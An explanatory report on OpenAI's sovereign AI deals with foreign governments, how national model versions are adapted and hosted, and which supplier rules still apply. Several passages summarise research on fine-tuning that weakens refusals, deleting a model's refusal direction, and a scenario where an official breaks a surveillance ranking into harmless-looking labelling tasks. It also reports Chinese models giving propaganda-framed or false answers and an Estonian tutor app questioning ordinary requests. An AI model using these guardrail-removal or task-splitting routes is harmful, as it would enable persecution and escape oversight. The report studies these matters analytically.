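# Sovereign AI partnerships and national versions of frontier models for foreign governments

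## What does a government get when it signs a sovereign AI deal?

A sovereign AI partnership is an agreement in which a technology company helps a state obtain artificial intelligence that the state can, to some degree, control. American companies have announced many since 2025, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has built a program around them. The terms vary widely. One government gets a large data center on its territory, another gets chatbot accounts for its schoolteachers, and another gets a monthly meeting where its officials and the company discuss what to do. The name alone is therefore a poor guide to what a government can do after signing that it could not do before.

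### Models, weights and rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it without asking the company that made it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. OpenAI keeps the weights of its most capable models private. Its customers send questions to servers that hold the weights and get answers back.

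Engineers call the work of producing those answers inference. Every question a user asks requires specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. A country with millions of chatbot users therefore depends on data centers, and its government may care a good deal about where they are located.

A supplier can limit what a customer does with a model in two ways, through post-training and through a usage policy. Post-training is further training that changes how an already trained model behaves, including which requests it refuses, what tone it takes, and how well it handles Greek or Arabic. A usage policy is a set of contractual rules about what customers may do. A refusal learned in post-training stays in the model wherever it runs, until somebody finds a way around it or retrains the model. A usage policy has an effect only if the supplier can notice a breach and is willing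 to act on it.

"Sovereign" means different things in different countries' AI projects. Often it refers to location. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI's report on the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, applies the word to the company's Australian partnership, under which its models would run in a Sydney data center. In Germany the word refers mainly to legal control. Government agencies there are to get OpenAI's tools through a cloud from SAP, the German software company, and Delos that meets German standards for privacy, security and legal oversight. Chile has used the word for a model of its own. According to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, the country's national AI center developed the open-source model from data collected in Latin America, and President Gabriel Boric said it made the region "an active and sovereign player". An Australian agency would be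 using OpenAI's models, without having one of its own as the Chilean center does.

A sovereign AI deal can include five components: chips, a data center to house them, access to a model, adaptation of the model to the country, and terms of use. Most deals include only some of these, and the components often belong to different parties. A data center in the country may be foreign-owned, and access to the model may be a subscription that the supplier can end. Adaptation changes the model's answers, while the terms of use specify what the government has promised not to do with the model.

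### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched its program on May 7, 2025, as an extension of Stargate, the American data center project it had announced that January with Oracle, SoftBank and President Trump. OpenAI said many countries had asked for their own Stargates. It offered them help with local data centers, a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, continued work on security and safety controls, and a start-up fund that would combine local money with OpenAI's. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

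OpenAI made a political case for these deals by promoting what it called "democratic AI". It defined this as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, such as people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was a window to steer much of it toward democratic AI. The argument assumes that governments will build on either American or Chinese AI. Axios also pointed to a commercial motive, since OpenAI needs customers abroad for its enormous investments to pay off, and noted that people in the United States and elsewhere disagree about what democratic AI means.

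The example about amassing control matters most here because it restrains the customer. The launch post names no procedure for holding a partner government to it, though OpenAI later linked the post to separate statements of principle. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the program as a way to help governments build AI capability "rooted in democratic values", but the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is an awkward fit because it is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI applies the phrase to the program and the AI it helps build, and makes no such claim about how the Emirates are governed.

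By January 2026, OpenAI counted eleven countries in its OpenAI for Countries program. *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, noted that each deal had a different structure. OpenAI's own descriptions, shortened here, support this.

| Country | Computing capacity in the country | Access to models | Training and start-ups |
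|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | New data center capacity | Public-sector modernization, no product named | Workforce and entrepreneurship programs |
| Australia | A$7 billion campus in Sydney with NEXTDC | Models run onshore for government and research | Courses for 1.5 million workers |
| Estonia | – | ChatGPT Edu in every secondary school | – |
| Germany | – | Tools for agencies through SAP and Delos | – |
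| Greece | – | AI tools in classrooms | Teacher training, start-up accelerator |
| Ireland | – | – | Help for small firms and founders |
| Italy | – | Credits for start-ups | Workforce readiness, mentoring |
| Norway | Stargate Norway | Research access for universities | – |
| South Korea | New capacity with Samsung and SK | – | Joint research with universities |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | – | National education and training programs |
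| United Kingdom | An infrastructure project | Wider access for researchers and start-ups | Programs for secondary students |

Six of the eleven entries involve new computing capacity. Training and help for start-ups, which fall outside the five components, appear in most entries. Adaptation barely appears. No entry describes a ChatGPT altered for one country's citizens, although the launch offer included this, and the nearest thing is research on Arabic-language models in the Emirates. No entry mentions anything a government has agreed not to do.

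OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer total. Malta joined in May 2026, in what OpenAI then called the program's latest partnership. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Singapore the same month, and Chile followed in November, which brings the total to at least fourteen countries. Including the four that belong only to the program's education branch (Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago) brings it to eighteen. In Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*, about the politician who now runs the program, Lehane says the program is already working with more than 50 countries. That figure seems to cover any kind of engagement, not just signed deals.

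### Norway: a data center that changed tenants

Even the count of eleven was generous, because it included a deal that OpenAI had not closed. In July 2025 Nscale (2025), a British cloud company, announced Stargate Norway with OpenAI and the Norwegian investor Aker. It described the project as sovereign AI infrastructure, although the Norwegian state was not one of the three. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a planned site at Narvik, in the far north, with 230 megawatts of capacity, an ambition to add 290 more, and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker would each own half. OpenAI welcomed the opportunity to be an "initial offtaker", meaning a customer that takes capacity from the start, but that wording did not commit it to renting any.

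In January 2026 OpenAI still listed Narvik as its first European infrastructure deployment. Three months later Microsoft took the space after OpenAI's talks with Nscale ended without an agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same site, the article reports. OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the facility (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft's new rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI still plans to lease capacity at Narvik through Microsoft, which Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* describes as the cheaper option.

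So Norway is getting a large private data center with American tenants, and its government is not a party to the commercial leases. It is unclear whether Norwegian universities will still get the research access that OpenAI had advertised. A state that hosts a data center has jurisdiction over the building and some leverage over its power supply, but it gets no share of the computing capacity unless a contract reserves one.

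Stargate UAE began with a similar plan, in which other companies build a data center and OpenAI is its first customer. The partners include G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. OpenAI expects the data center to be the largest AI infrastructure project in the Middle East.

### Greece and the education deals

Greece's deal with OpenAI covers software and support for schools and start-ups, but no chips or data center. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and several ministers signed a memorandum with the company in September 2025, alongside the Onassis Foundation, a private charity that took on the day-to-day work (OpenAI, 2025). Greece would pilot ChatGPT Edu, the edition of ChatGPT for schools and universities, starting with teachers at selected upper-secondary schools. A task force from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the foundation would oversee the pilot, and expansion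 would depend on the results. A separate accelerator would give Greek start-ups credits for OpenAI's technology, mentoring from its engineers and a trip to its San Francisco headquarters.

In a May 2026 progress update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the accelerator had picked 21 start-ups from 240 applications. The update has no figure for the Greek classrooms.

Greece is also in the first group of Education for Countries, which OpenAI (2026) announced in January. The other members are Estonia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the association of Italian university rectors. Estonia is the furthest along, with a nationwide deployment. The offer combines ChatGPT Edu with teacher training, certificates and research on learning outcomes. According to the May update, over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training, and 44,000 active users there sent 1.5 million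 prompts in the first month, about 34 each. In Jordan, more than a million students had used an AI education assistant named Siraj. In an early survey of Slovak university educators, more than nine in ten said they were more productive, and they estimated that they saved around five hours a week.

These figures come from OpenAI, and they measure use and satisfaction. They don't yet show whether pupils learn more, which OpenAI is studying with the University of Tartu and Stanford among some 20,000 Estonian students. Still, the education deals have delivered something countable, while the Norwegian deal, judged against its own announcement, has not. Accounts on an existing service are much easier to provide than a data center that needs a lot of power, but they are also easier to withdraw, and they leave the government with nothing it could run by itself.

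### Chile: an agreement to explore

On November 17, 2026, Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI at a conference in California. Such a document records what two parties intend and usually binds neither. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a non-binding pact and quotes OpenAI's summary: "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment". It leaves each side's contributions to later agreements. OpenAI also says the partnership is backed by the American SI Exports Program, a US Commerce Department scheme to promote American AI abroad.

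Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), from a Chilean broadcaster, gives the fullest account of the agreement. The science ministry and OpenAI will explore AI for the ministry's administrative work, practical training for civil servants, and support for start-ups. In the initial phase, a committee should meet monthly to review priorities, adoption, training and risks. It will choose which public bodies and uses come first, and will judge success by perceived time savings, service quality and satisfaction. Nearly all of the plan is worded conditionally. For example, the ministry "may request" OpenAI's support in taking up new models, and help for start-ups "could include" access to OpenAI's technology.

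Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country to establish such a direct collaboration with OpenAI. Argentina had been on the company's list since January, so the claim is true only if Chile's collaboration is more direct than Argentina's.

On paper, Chile has so far gained only a committee. The memorandum still has some value, since it gives OpenAI a regular seat with the officials who will choose the first uses, and purchases may follow. But a document's form is a weak guide to its substance. Singapore's agreement is also a memorandum of understanding, yet the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* describes it as a commitment of more than S$300 million by OpenAI, the supplier, with a laboratory at its center. Constantin notes that Abu Dhabi signed four deals with OpenAI in the same month as Chile, covering permits and investments.

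### Other suppliers, and what outsiders can read

OpenAI competes for government customers with the American companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic, as well as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Microsoft, Google and Amazon own worldwide networks of data centers and can supply computing along with models. Anthropic and Cohere mainly sell models. Mistral has released many of its models with open weights, so a government can run them on its own machines. A foreign data center used by one of these companies is not necessarily part of a sovereign deal. Microsoft's lease at Narvik, for example, is an ordinary rental from a private landlord.

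For most of the agreements above, the public has seen only an announcement written by the company or ministry that wants credit for the deal, not the contract, if there is one. Malta's deal, for example, gives all residents and Maltese citizens abroad a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid edition, once they complete a free course on using AI. That promise is as concrete as any in the program, but the company did not disclose the financial details, according to CNA's *OpenAI seals deal in Malta to give all Maltese access to ChatGPT*. Other terms may matter more than the price, but press releases rarely reproduce the clauses covering what a government may not do with its model, whether the supplier can see how officials use it, or who can switch it off.

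## How is a frontier model adapted for one country, and where does it run?

Technical choices determine some of what the contracts keep private. The supplier's changes to a model determine which answers citizens and officials get from it. Who could stop an official from misusing the model, and who could cut off the whole country's access, dep
end on where it runs.

OpenAI wants governments to adapt its models rather than build their own. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models, and that the others need the best available model adapted to their languages, laws and culture. The only example it names is a pilot in Estonian schools. OpenAI's January list of partnerships mentioned only ChatGPT Edu in Estonia, but students there now use a version that behaves quite differently from the standard product.

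### Estonia's tutor

OpenAI (2025) announced the Estonian deal in February 2025 and promised ChatGPT Edu to 10th and 11th graders by that September. Riin Saadjärv, who heads education technology at the education ministry, says in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that the country had wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with Mistral, but Mistral's product was not ready.

Estonian students had to wait until late January 2026 to use ITI, an AI app for schools. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment passed in December 2025. Apolitical's case study, written with help from AI, gives the fullest account of the app. When a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but ITI first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time.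 It keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the team continuously tests the app against them.

The app also has to recognize warning signs in a chat and direct the student to local help. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation behind the program, told Thian in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that advice to call 911 is no use in a country where the emergency number is 112.

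Many students find the app tiresome. When a journalist asked it for the pen names of the Estonian writer Eduard Vilde, it replied by asking why the journalist wanted to know. The journalist then interviewed Visak for ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, and he agreed that the app should sometimes just answer and said his team would keep adjusting it.

Apolitical reports that by March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. OpenAI's statement in May that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 Estonian students therefore seems to count everyone with access. The program later expanded to more grades, but in November ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* put weekly student use at about 3,200, or one in six license holders. Some students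 said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster. When the global version is also available, a government can expect to lose users if it changes the national version in ways they don't like.

### Five ways to change a model

The shallowest adaptation is a system instruction, which is text that the operator places before every conversation and users normally don't see. It can set the language, tone and role, and name subjects to avoid. Writing one takes little more than staff time, and whoever runs the deployment can change it within minutes. It is fairly weak, because a persistent user can sometimes get the model to ignore it. ITI relies on this method at least in part. Thian reports that the foundation's research team refines the system instructions in response to feedback, and the Estonian Language Institute helps with language and cultural accuracy. It is unclear whether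 OpenAI has also trained the model further for Estonia.

In retrieval, software searches a collection of national documents, such as laws or textbooks, for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. This gives the model better facts to answer from without changing its general behavior. Most of the cost is in assembling the collection and keeping it current. Whoever manages the collection can reverse a change by adding or deleting a document, although deleting one doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The Estonian foundation plans to build more connections between ITI and the national curriculum.

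Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They can block text or substitute a fixed reply, but they can't teach the model anything. They need much less computing power than the model, and the operator of the server can switch them off. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports canned refusals from two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, which probably come from a filter. China's internet regulator also expects companies to use filters. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies improved the software that recognizes and blocks politically sensitive content.

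Post-training changes the weights, so the new behavior no longer depends on an instruction or a filter. It can change the model's refusals, tone and political emphasis, or give it a habit of asking questions. The supplier needs example answers, computing time and a new round of safety tests, and may have to repeat the work whenever it releases a better base model. The supplier can return to an earlier copy of the weights, but a government that only has access to the model can't. OpenAI chose fine-tuning over retraining to cut the cost of a reported version of ChatGPT for the UAE, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

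Training a model from scratch gives a country the most control but is by far the most expensive option. The developer chooses the data, the languages and the design, and no foreign supplier can withdraw the model. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes models that a Russian team trained from scratch for the Russian language. The team published three of them as open models and kept the stronger Lite, Pro and MAX versions on its own servers. A model built this way may not be a frontier model, so a government that wants the best available capability will usually have to adapt someone else's.

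Estonia's agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027, and the foundation is seeking a new provider to take over until the end of August 2028. The change will show how much of its adaptation Estonia can take to another supplier. The tutoring criteria, helpline numbers and teaching materials should transfer easily, but the system instructions will need adjusting because models respond differently to the same text. Any post-training by OpenAI would stay with OpenAI. The tender is worth up to €2 million for at least 30,000 accounts over 18 months, including adaptation and support, or at most €3.70 per account per month.

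### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Post-training for a ministry or a school system may change more than the supplier intended. Several teams have found that a model refuses fewer harmful requests after further training, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews the earlier work. One team compromised the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, just by training it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Another team looked for the harmless examples that most damaged safety and found that they were often in list, bullet-point or mathematical formats. This is a concern for governments, whose files contain many lists. Deliberately removing a model's guardrails takes very little data, and one group reported doing it to GPT-4 with 340 examples.

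*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because it disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output, which normally steers harmful requests toward a refusal. This would also explain why engineers can often recover the lost refusals. The experiments start from a chat model that refuses nearly every prompt in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. Another language model judges each answer, and the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer, starts close to zero. Fine-tuning then makes the example answers more likely by minimizing L = −E[log π(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. If the examples include no refusals, nothing in this objective preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

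*RefusalGuard* (2026) trained two more recent small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same school mathematics using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Safety fell substantially in both models, though less than after training on harmful material. The paper's own protective method preserved refusals much better, but it can reduce performance somewhat. In a separate test with harmful training data, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.5 percent on the mathematics problems with the protective method and 72.5 percent with LoRA.

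*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a way to repair a fine-tuned model's guardrails without further training. It builds on the finding that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal calculations. Earlier researchers had deleted that direction from a model's weights, which reliably and permanently disabled its guardrails. The proposed repair copies the direction from the original model into the fine-tuned one. An engineer who has the weights could also delete the direction.

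Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than today's frontier models, so the effect may differ in size in frontier models. A supplier that tests its national version before release could also notice the damage and repair it, but a ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own files might never test for it.

### Can a supplier install a political line, or remove one?

The best evidence on making a model follow a political line comes from China, where the state requires it. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Many services must pass a security assessment before release.

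Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, testing seven models in 2023 and two in 2025. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer far more often than the American ones. BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while no American model exceeded 2.8 percent. Some answers obscured the truth with false information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

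The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weak technology or different training data can't fully explain the gap. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested also predates the 2023 rules, and it refused least among the Chinese models. But Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. The study also doesn't separate the effects of post-training from those of filters or of training on the censored Chinese internet.

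Counting refusals captures only part of how a model handles political questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. All the models detected the political content in the questions but handled it differently. Alibaba's Qwen answered every question, so a test that looked only for refusals would have found no problem, but 94 percent of its answers used the Communist Party's framing. DeepSeek used that framing in 78 percent of its answers, and 34 percent of its answers contained factual errors.

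What a model refuses to discuss can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen massacre. In Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models avoided a political request without openly refusing it in 23 percent of answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than the country where the developer was based, but they counted open refusals and so may have missed this kind of evasion. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, their main language, which suggests that their developers tuned them for a domestic audience. Some of those refusals were not censorship, since a model could also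 decline to answer because it had no information about a politician.

Small tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making political discrimination look more widespread than it is. An early check in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* used only eight prompts per comparison, so one changed answer moved the result by 12.5 percentage points. That check seemed to show discrimination in models from several countries, but the later results showed it mostly in Chinese models that run on their developers' servers.

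A supplier can also export a political outlook without meaning to. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and scored how favorable each description was. The scores differed between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu who helped lead a risk analysis of the Estonian program, warns in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* of "value drift", a gradual influence through a model's choice of examples and its unstated assumptions. She wants Estonians to make such choices openly rather than leave them to a foreign company's default settings.

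Removing censorship from a model has proved hard to verify. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the American company Perplexity tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, by identifying about 300 censored topics and retraining the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. The result, R1-1776, kept its reasoning ability and appeared to answer freely. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that only the full-precision version answered, while an 8-bit version again refused in line with the Communist Party's positions. An 8-bit version stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A government that uses one to save on chips could bring back behavior that its supplier believed it had removed, so it needs to test the exact copy it will run, in the languages its citizens speak.

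Post-training can change a model's politics substantially, but probably not reliably, because the results vary a lot with the language of the question and how the operator stores the weights.

### Four hosting modes

A government may run a model in the supplier's cloud abroad, in a data center at home that an American company operates, or on a disconnected installation that its own staff run. The fourth possibility is that it receives the weights with the freedom to use them as it likes. Contracts can move some of the powers around, but the usual division is this:

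| Hosting mode | Who can read the traffic? | Who can update the model? | Who can refuse a request? | Who can cut off service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud abroad | Supplier, within its privacy terms | Supplier | The model, the supplier's filters and its staff | Supplier, on its own decision or its government's order; the customer state, by blocking access |
| Domestic data center, US operator | Operator, and the supplier if the contract allows | Supplier, through the operator | The model, plus any filters the supplier or operator runs | Supplier, operator or either government |
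| Disconnected installation | The state | The state, using versions the supplier delivers | The model as delivered, plus the state's own filters | The state; the supplier only slowly, by withholding updates or renewals |
| Weights handed over | The state | The state | Whatever refusals the state leaves in the model | The state |

Estonia uses a variant of the arrangement in which the model runs in the supplier's cloud. OpenAI and Google had to agree to store the program's data in specified data centers, and Visak says that all data stays in Europe. This brings the data under European privacy law, but the companies still operate the service, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad.

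Moving the servers into the country gives the government more leverage. It has jurisdiction over the building and possibly the staff, and it can seize equipment or forbid certain exports of data. But seizing a server may not give it a usable model, because the operator can encrypt the weights and may allow only approved software to load them.

A disconnected installation has no link to the internet or to the supplier. Intelligence agencies and armies favor this setup for secret material. The weights are inside the country, but the supplier can still encrypt them, restrict what administrators may do and require a license that expires. These controls distinguish the installation from a handover of the model. They may delay a determined state that holds the machines, but the supplier could not detect an attempt to break the controls.

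Any government can already obtain the fourth mode by downloading an open-weight model. It can then retrain the model for purposes the developer would be unlikely to choose, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese developer's model. But a government needs the supplier's consent to obtain the private weights of the most capable American models.

### What keys and deletion promises hide

Short of disconnection, governments often ask to hold their own encryption keys and ask the supplier to promise not to retain their data. Both protections reduce what the supplier can see.

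Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the key can read it. If a ministry keeps the key on its own equipment, a supplier that receives a court order for the ministry's stored files can hand over only scrambled text. The ministry can also make those files unreadable by withdrawing the key. But a model has to process readable text, so in an ordinary system the server decrypts each question in its memory before answering. Some newer chips keep the memory encrypted as well and can prove to the customer which software is running. Even then, the supplier can enforce its rules through an automated filter in that software, without its staff reading the questions.

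A supplier that promises not to retain data deletes each question and answer after processing them. A filter can still block an obviously forbidden request immediately, but the supplier no longer has the records it would need to notice a pattern over weeks or to investigate after a newspaper reports abuse.

A promise not to train on data is weaker than either, though people easily confuse it with them. OpenAI is not allowed to use Estonian students' chats to train its models, but the app still has to process every message to detect signs of distress. The University of Tartu's study, which OpenAI and Stanford are helping to run, also draws on students' chat logs. Estonia restricts access separately by classifying the chats as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's consent. The new tender's terms also bar schools and system administrators from seeing the content.

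### One request in four places

Suppose an interior ministry official uploads 50,000 social media posts with the writers' names and asks the model to rank the writers by hostility to the government.

If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, it may well refuse the official's request. If the official rephrases the request until the model complies, a filter may flag the conversation and an employee may review it. The supplier can warn the ministry, close the official's account or end the contract, as Microsoft ended some services for an Israeli military unit in 2025. None of this happens automatically, and if the ministry has negotiated zero retention, the reviewer may have no record of the conversation.

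The same sequence can happen in a domestic data center if the operator passes the warning on. But the government can interfere there by classifying the work as a state secret, forbidding the operator to send logs abroad, or threatening local staff. The supplier can still stop serving the model, but it may have to decide with less information and with expensive equipment at risk on the state's territory.

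On a disconnected installation, the model's own refusals are the only safeguard against misuse. An official can rephrase a prohibited request a hundred times without the supplier knowing. If the supplier later trains the model to refuse more reliably, the ministry can decline the update and keep the old version.

A state that has the weights can remove the refusal by training the model further or editing the weights directly. It might even weaken the refusal by accident, through harmless fine-tuning on its own case files. The supplier's contract may still forbid the ranking, but to enforce it the supplier would have to discover the breach and sue the government, perhaps in that government's own courts.

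The official could also avoid the forbidden question by asking the model to label each post as critical, neutral or supportive, which is an ordinary task in market research, and then adding up the labels for each person in a spreadsheet. In a Chinese-language test for *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, researchers asked four Chinese models to label items by their potential to bring people together for collective action. Three complied. They labeled mild political criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time and recognized apolitical coordination in every case. The test didn't rank any citizens, but it shows that models can do the kind of sorting a censor or police analyst might want. A filter that looks at one post at a time would probably miss the purpose. Someone would have to see the whole job to catch it, and governments that ask for privacy seek to prevent that.

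### Control for the supplier is dependence for the state

Every power that would help a supplier stop this official also gives a government some reason to distrust the supplier. A supplier that can read the traffic may learn state secrets, and a court in its home country may order it to hand them over. Updates can make a model more likely to refuse to help with persecution, but they can also change how it discusses the country's history or break a service that officials use daily. Cutting off service is the supplier's strongest sanction, but a foreign government could use it just as effectively in a trade dispute.

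Europeans worry about this dependence even when their purposes are harmless. AI Leap commissioned the risk analysis that Sutrop helped lead, and its summary lists 12 risks. One is that an app controlled by an external provider might convey values that conflict with Estonia's. As Visak says in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* (Plantera), "This technology is the face of its makers." Other risks are that a provider might raise its prices beyond what the state budget can easily bear, or that a service the app depends on might fail and disrupt teaching. The analysis also lists a risk of independence, which is that an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service.

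OpenAI for Germany places a local company, Delos Cloud, between German agencies and the American suppliers. Delos Cloud is an SAP subsidiary whose platform runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP (2025) planned the launch for 2026. SAP intends to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 GPUs for AI, Verdict reports, and the partners may extend the service to other industries and European markets if demand and regulation allow. Delos Cloud would have far fewer GPUs than the 100,000 once planned for Narvik, but German agencies would have a much clearer claim to use its capacity.

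In the announcement on OpenAI's website, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promises "the highest standards of sovereignty", along with privacy, compliance and operational resilience. The arrangement should make it harder for OpenAI or a foreign court to read German files, because a German company, Delos, operates the cloud. It offers less protection if the US government orders Microsoft and OpenAI to stop supplying Germany. Delos might be able to keep existing machines running for a time, depending on whether its data centers hold a working copy of the weights and whether the software needs regular approval or updates from the United States. Even if it could, it would get no new versions of the model.

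The German design also has a drawback for OpenAI. If Delos keeps the logs and OpenAI can't see them, OpenAI has to rely on Delos to notice and report prohibited uses. That may be reasonable in Germany, where courts, data protection authorities and a free press can investigate how an agency uses its software. But a government without those checks could ask for the same architecture and cite the same reasons. The supplier would then have to trust a local operator that answers to the officials whose conduct is in question.

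## Which of the supplier's rules still apply in a national version?

If a supplier can't watch what officials do with a national version, a lot depends on its written rules. OpenAI published its rules for such versions on February 6, 2026, in the localization statement that also mentioned the Estonian pilot. OpenAI uses "localization" to mean adapting a model to a country's language, laws and culture. It added a link to the statement in its OpenAI for Countries launch post the same day.

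Only some of the commitments in OpenAI's statement apply everywhere its models run, although OpenAI introduces them all that way. The red-line principles cover all deployments, and OpenAI explicitly includes OpenAI for Countries. Under these principles, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It commits to safeguarding people's privacy when they interact with AI.

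The other commitments are promises to consumers and cover only what OpenAI calls first-party products, those offered directly to the public, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of its facts. Users keep easy access to safety-critical information. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also point out anything it adds because of a law.

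The red lines are broad, and OpenAI doesn't define persecution or mass surveillance in them. The ranking that the interior ministry official wanted in the earlier example would surely count. Screening the public posts of visa applicants is harder to classify. The privacy principle would do little for the people in the official's ranking, because it protects people in their interactions with AI and they never used the model. They would have to rely on the ban on persecution, or on a separate rule against giving out people's private information.

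### What an operator can override

The commitments come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. It gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can override a system rule. Users, and developers who build products on OpenAI's models, can override a user-level rule if they do so explicitly. The model may drop a guideline because of just a hint in the conversation.

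The developer of a national version would usually be a ministry or its contractor. The table shows how the October 2025 rules apply to such a product and to the public ChatGPT.

| Rule | Level | Public ChatGPT | Version run by or for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persecution or mass surveillance | Red line | Applies | Applies |
| No political persuasion aimed at particular people or groups | Root | Applies | Applies |
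| Tell users what the law has removed | System | Applies, and OpenAI promises it publicly | Applies unless OpenAI overrides it |
| Answer from an objective point of view | User | OpenAI promises that localization won't change it | The operator can override it |
| Do not lie | User | OpenAI promises that localization won't change it | The operator can override it, within the usage policy |
| Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial | Guideline | Outside the promise on localization | The operator can override it |

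An operator can therefore give a model a political outlook. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and says it generally gives developers this kind of broad latitude. It encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises too, but doesn't require them to.

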